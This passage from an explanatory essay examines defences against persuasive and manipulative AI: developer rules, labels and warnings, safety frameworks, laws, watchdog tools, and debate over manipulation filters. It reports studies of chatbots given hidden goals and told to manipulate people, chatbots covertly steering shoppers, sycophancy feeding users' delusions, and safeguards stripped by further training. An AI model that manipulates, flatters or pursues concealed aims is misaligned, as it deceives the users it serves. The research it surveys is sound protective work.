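| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% |
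| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, which works well when nearly all the theories are false. This approach would work much less well for questions about which beings matter morally, because developers can't consult a fact-check and would have to choose a side or let the model argue for any side.

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could make it less persuasive on any subject. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, these limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, though the AI still matched them. The same limits would make an assistant much worse at summarising a report or explaining a diagnosis, so companies have little reason to adopt them. A developer could apply them only to political conversations, but would need a reliable way to recognise such conversations.

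### Why one developer's rules are not enough

All of these rules depend on whoever controls the model. Anyone can download an openly available model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it later. Further training can also remove a closed model's safeguards, as it did for the version of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues used.

Refusals are a weak defence against determined attackers, because a propagandist whom one company turns away can use another company's model or an open one, which can be persuasive even if it is small enough to run on a laptop. Refusals are a better defence for people who already use an assistant every day, because those users were not looking for one that lies when they chose it, and most will not go looking for one later.

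Open models can also help defenders, who can use them to check a company's chatbot without trusting that company or sending it private conversations. A propagandist with an open model still has to reach an audience. Identity checks on social media and rules against fake accounts would apply whichever model the propagandist used.

### Labels, warnings and disclosure

Many proposed laws would require companies to tell people when a machine wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made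 no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But an argument can change people's opinions even if they rate it poorly, so experiments that measure opinions before and after are more informative.

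AI labels may fail in chatbot conversations because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, yet at least 98% of them realised they had talked to an AI. A second group saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

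| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying that it was an AI | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Participants who saw the instructions shifted half as much, argued back more and supported harsher penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say whether the aim, the method or the attempt at concealment made the difference. A disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, as they point out, and a covert campaign would not write one. They add that people may stop noticing such disclosures after seeing many of them.

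General warnings don't have that problem, because they don't require the persuader to cooperate. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that mostly argued against their existing views on housing or other political issues. Some participants first got a short warning that AI models can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

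The size of this effect depends on how the results are combined. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed only about 2.1 points from an average shift of about 8.4 points without a warning. The reduction therefore seems closer to a quarter than a half, though the 8.4-point estimate is very uncertain. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, when it was most likely to work.

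A warning could also make people resist good arguments. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning makes chatbots less effective at correcting false beliefs. If it halved both kinds of persuasion, it would protect people from manipulation but make it harder for them to learn from AI.

People may be harder to protect from AI persuasion when shopping than in politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers towards promoted products, and only 17.9% of the shoppers noticed. Explicit warnings and labels raised that figure only to 35.1%.

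### What developers have promised

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four dangers that could stop the company from releasing a model. The highest level of persuasive danger was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is close to super-persuasion in the strong sense. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. It said it would address the risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

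OpenAI's new criteria help to explain the change, since they require a tracked danger to be measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Most harm from persuasion would be gradual, and people could correct much of it. But in the argument about cosmic resources, the harm starts gradually and later becomes impossible to remedy, so a policy that applies only at that point may come too late.

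In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company would then have to consider stronger safeguards.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies that researchers at Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that favoured one option. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one version, instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear.

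In the policy studies, the version told to manipulate people used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the version that only had the hidden goal, but it was no better at changing people's minds. Counting manipulative replies would therefore be a poor way for a developer to measure its model's influence. The two versions differed on some measures in the finance and health studies, and results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a model that passes the test in one setting could fail it in another.

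The test also has a limit that more data would not remove. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real harm, so participants risked only small bonuses. The threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm, so deciding whether a model has reached it will always require a judgement about how far results with small stakes apply to large ones.

### Protecting vulnerable users

OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians had compared answers from GPT-4o and a new version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations with users in distress. The new version gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer in conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or similar problems, and 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally dependent on the model.

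A percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad answers remain. A fall of 52% could mean a drop from 40 bad answers in every hundred to 19, or from four to two. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower. The clinicians agreed only about three-quarters of the time. Most importantly, the company measured only the replies, so although a better reply probably helps someone in crisis, these tests can't show how many users recovered sooner or avoided a breakdown.

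Reducing sycophancy would address false beliefs before they have had time to grow. Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that this would prevent some delusional spirals. But users tend to prefer flattery, so a company that reduces it may lose them to one that doesn't. This is a reason to set an industry-wide standard.

Age limits protect a group that many people consider especially vulnerable. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Such limits work only if a company can tell how old its users are, and they may send some teenagers to services with fewer safeguards. They would not have protected Eugene Torres or Allan Brooks, who were both adults when they fell into delusional spirals.

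### What the laws cover

The European Union, California and China have all passed rules that bear on manipulative chatbots, but each targets a different part of the problem.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (since February 2025) | Bans AI that distorts behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Persuasion with accurate arguments, and manipulation whose harm is small or hard to prove |
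| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | Chatbots must let people know that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | What the chatbot is trying to achieve |
| California's Senate Bill 243 (since January 2026) | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal users, and known minors must get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Delusions, flattery, and political or commercial persuasion |
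| China's rules on human-like AI services (since July 2026; details from the December 2025 draft) | Providers must step in when users become dependent or suicidal, remind them to pause after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors | AI that persuades without imitating a human personality or forming an emotional bond |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation, and companies that break it can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. But if an assistant nudged ten million people half a point towards one party, hardly any of them would suffer the significant harm that the law requires, and no single conversation would look unusual. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which is one reason their tests also count outcomes that fall short of the law's standard.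 The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not stop every government from using persuasive AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers borrow from a separate EU law on political advertising, which doesn't govern chatbots but requires campaigns to label their adverts and name the sponsor. A similar rule for persuasive AI could require campaigns to disclose what they told a chatbot to argue for, and let auditors check. Given Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results, such a rule would probably do more to limit harm than the AI label that Article 50 requires.

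The California law lets people sue if a violation harms them. From July 2027, it also requires companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that companies are better at detecting it, so the reports will be easier to interpret if researchers can find out what happened to those users afterwards.

China's draft goes further on dependence than either of the others. It prohibits providers from designing services to replace social contact or control users' psychology, but it also requires them to use training data that reflects the country's "core socialist values". A government with the power to stop companies from steering their users can use that power to steer them itself, so a strong rule against manipulation needs some limit on the regulator too.

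### AI tools that support a user's judgement

Laws and company rules protect people only from the systems they cover, but an assistant that works for the user could guard against other systems. Forethought imagines tools that trace where a claim came from, highlight language that persuades without informing, or warn someone about an action they may regret.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a separate open model to monitor a conversation for signs of manipulation, such as flattery or a bias towards one brand, and warns the user through an animated dog. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), they tested it with 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to manipulate them at certain points.

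People without the tool followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who got warnings at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. Explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. People who also had to type a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not clearly better than no tool. Each group had only about 30 people, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a warning should be brief and well timed.

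The warnings did not make people better at noticing manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never marked a manipulative message. Participants almost never marked flattery, although it produced the highest compliance of any tactic. Conversations that correct false beliefs also seem to build no lasting skill at telling true from false, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). People who rely on such tools may therefore be no safer when the tools are switched off or get something wrong.

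The quality of these tools is therefore very important, and it is hard to judge. Forethought worries that people will trust an early, flawed tool so much that a better one can't replace it, or will trust one that doesn't track the truth at all. It also expects persuaders to adapt, for example by using subtler language to avoid detection. But it thinks defenders would still have the advantage, because removing crude rhetoric would already help and a claim's origins are hard to fake.

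Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) describes a proposal by Tom Davidson to train AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. The AI could then flag such arguments as ones that should hardly change users' minds, however convincing they feel. Testing it on questions with known answers would be one way to decide how much to trust it.

Forethought hopes that what such a tool learns from these questions would also apply to ethics, but this is uncertain. Some tricks, such as quoting only one side, probably mislead people on any subject. But a good moral argument may look very different from a good argument about history or medicine, and a tool trained on those subjects might wrongly reject it.

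### Can a defender recognise a manipulative message?

Filters face a deeper version of this problem, which Paul Christiano and Wei Dai have debated. Christiano argued that it takes about as much skill to recognise a manipulative message as to write one:

1. An attacker's AI drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to make the target do what the attacker wants.
2. To choose it, the AI has to predict how the target will react.
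3. An equally capable AI working for the target can make the same prediction.
4. If the message would work for a reason the target wouldn't endorse, the defender can block it, explain the trick or discount its effect.

Suppose someone would conclude, after careful reflection, that half of all distant galaxies should stay untouched. An attacker finds a message that makes this person answer 70%, regardless of what they would conclude on reflection. An assistant that knows this will expect to hear 70% after the message, so the answer gives it no reason to revise its estimate of what the person really wants. The attack fails to steer the assistant but still does damage, because the person's own opinion has become a worse guide to their values.

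Christiano added that defenders have some practical advantages. They can ignore messages from strangers. Defenders could also require anyone who wants their attention to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so that attackers would pay even if the defender noticed the manipulation only afterwards.

Dai asked how this would work against an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about morality. The attacker's AI makes a philosophical mistake, without threatening or obviously lying. Neither the target nor the target's AI can detect the mistake, because nobody knows which ways of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy. The fourth step also requires the defender to know what its user would endorse after careful reflection, and nobody has a precise account of what that reflection involves.

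Christiano replied that an attacker who keeps pushing in one direction leaves a statistical trace. Suppose natural replies push the listener randomly towards or away from a conclusion, and the attacker always drafts four and sends the one that pushes furthest towards it. A single reply would barely stand out, because its push averages only about one standard deviation above normal. After ten replies, the total push would be more than three times as large as chance typically produces.

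But this works only if the defender knows what a natural conversation would look like. If the conclusion is correct, honest replies will also keep supporting it. The defender sees only the replies that arrive, not the drafts the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell a biased selection from a good case. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty for questions whose answer depends on something other people know and the defender doesn't.

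The defender could instead look for people who suddenly start saying things they would not normally say. Dai suggested that if he changed his mind in an unexpected direction and wanted to tell Christiano, his assistant might warn him that Christiano's filter would treat him as compromised. In his scenario, moral progress would depend on which changes of mind the filters treated as normal. If the filters were wrong from the start, people might be unable to discuss how to fix them, since every suggestion could look like an attack.

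Forethought warns that some people may ask for such a filter to protect them from views they now find reprehensible but which may be correct. At least for arguments about values, it is therefore safer for a filter to deliver a message with a warning than to silently remove it.

Christiano suggested not relying on filters for these questions while the danger is greatest. People could put off large moral decisions and tell their AI systems not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He was more worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and tell their assistants not to interfere.

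### Delaying decisions about space

Delaying irreversible decisions about cosmic resources while persuasive AI is new and poorly understood would give people time to correct beliefs it has corrupted. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should spend a long period working out what it values before doing anything that could close off better futures. He called this the "long reflection".

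Christiano guesses that waiting 1,000 years would reduce the future's possible value by only about a millionth. If a permanent mistake would halve the future's value, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of such a mistake by more than two in a million.

Enforcing a delay could do far more harm than the delay itself. The economist Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection would need a government powerful enough to hold everyone back, and that this government might never give up its power. If there were even a 1% chance that the enforcer locked in its own values and halved the value of the future, the expected loss would be 0.5%, or 5,000 times the loss from the delay itself. The risk of a plan for delay therefore depends much more on who enforces it than on how long it lasts.

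The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers a modest starting point because it forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It doesn't clearly settle who owns resources mined there, and since 2015 the United States has allowed its citizens to own what they extract from asteroids. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice, which is far too short when people might want to put off decisions about using space resources for decades.

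A treaty to delay decisions about space resources could be much narrower than a world government. Countries could ban launches of settlement probes to other stars until a later conference, since such launches would be among the hardest steps to undo. Within the solar system, they could grant mining rights that expire after 20 years, so companies could mine an asteroid without owning it forever. Expiry dates would help only if companies that grew rich from mining could not easily win permanent claims at the next negotiation.

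Such a treaty would also have to remove the reason to race. A country that expects its rival to cheat may launch first, and a single launch could be enough to break the agreement. Each side would need ways to inspect the other's launches, and some assurance that it would not lose its share by waiting. Christiano's proposal to let AI systems gather resources for their owners while people deliberate is one way to give that assurance, provided the systems are faithful.

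Delaying decisions about space resources would achieve little if people spent the time listening to highly persuasive AI. Forethought suggests agreeing on which AI methods deserve trust before anyone knows what conclusions they will produce, because people tend to reject a method once its results contradict their views. Governments could apply this to space by testing AI advisers on other questions and choosing which to use before any government knows whose claims to asteroids the advice will favour.
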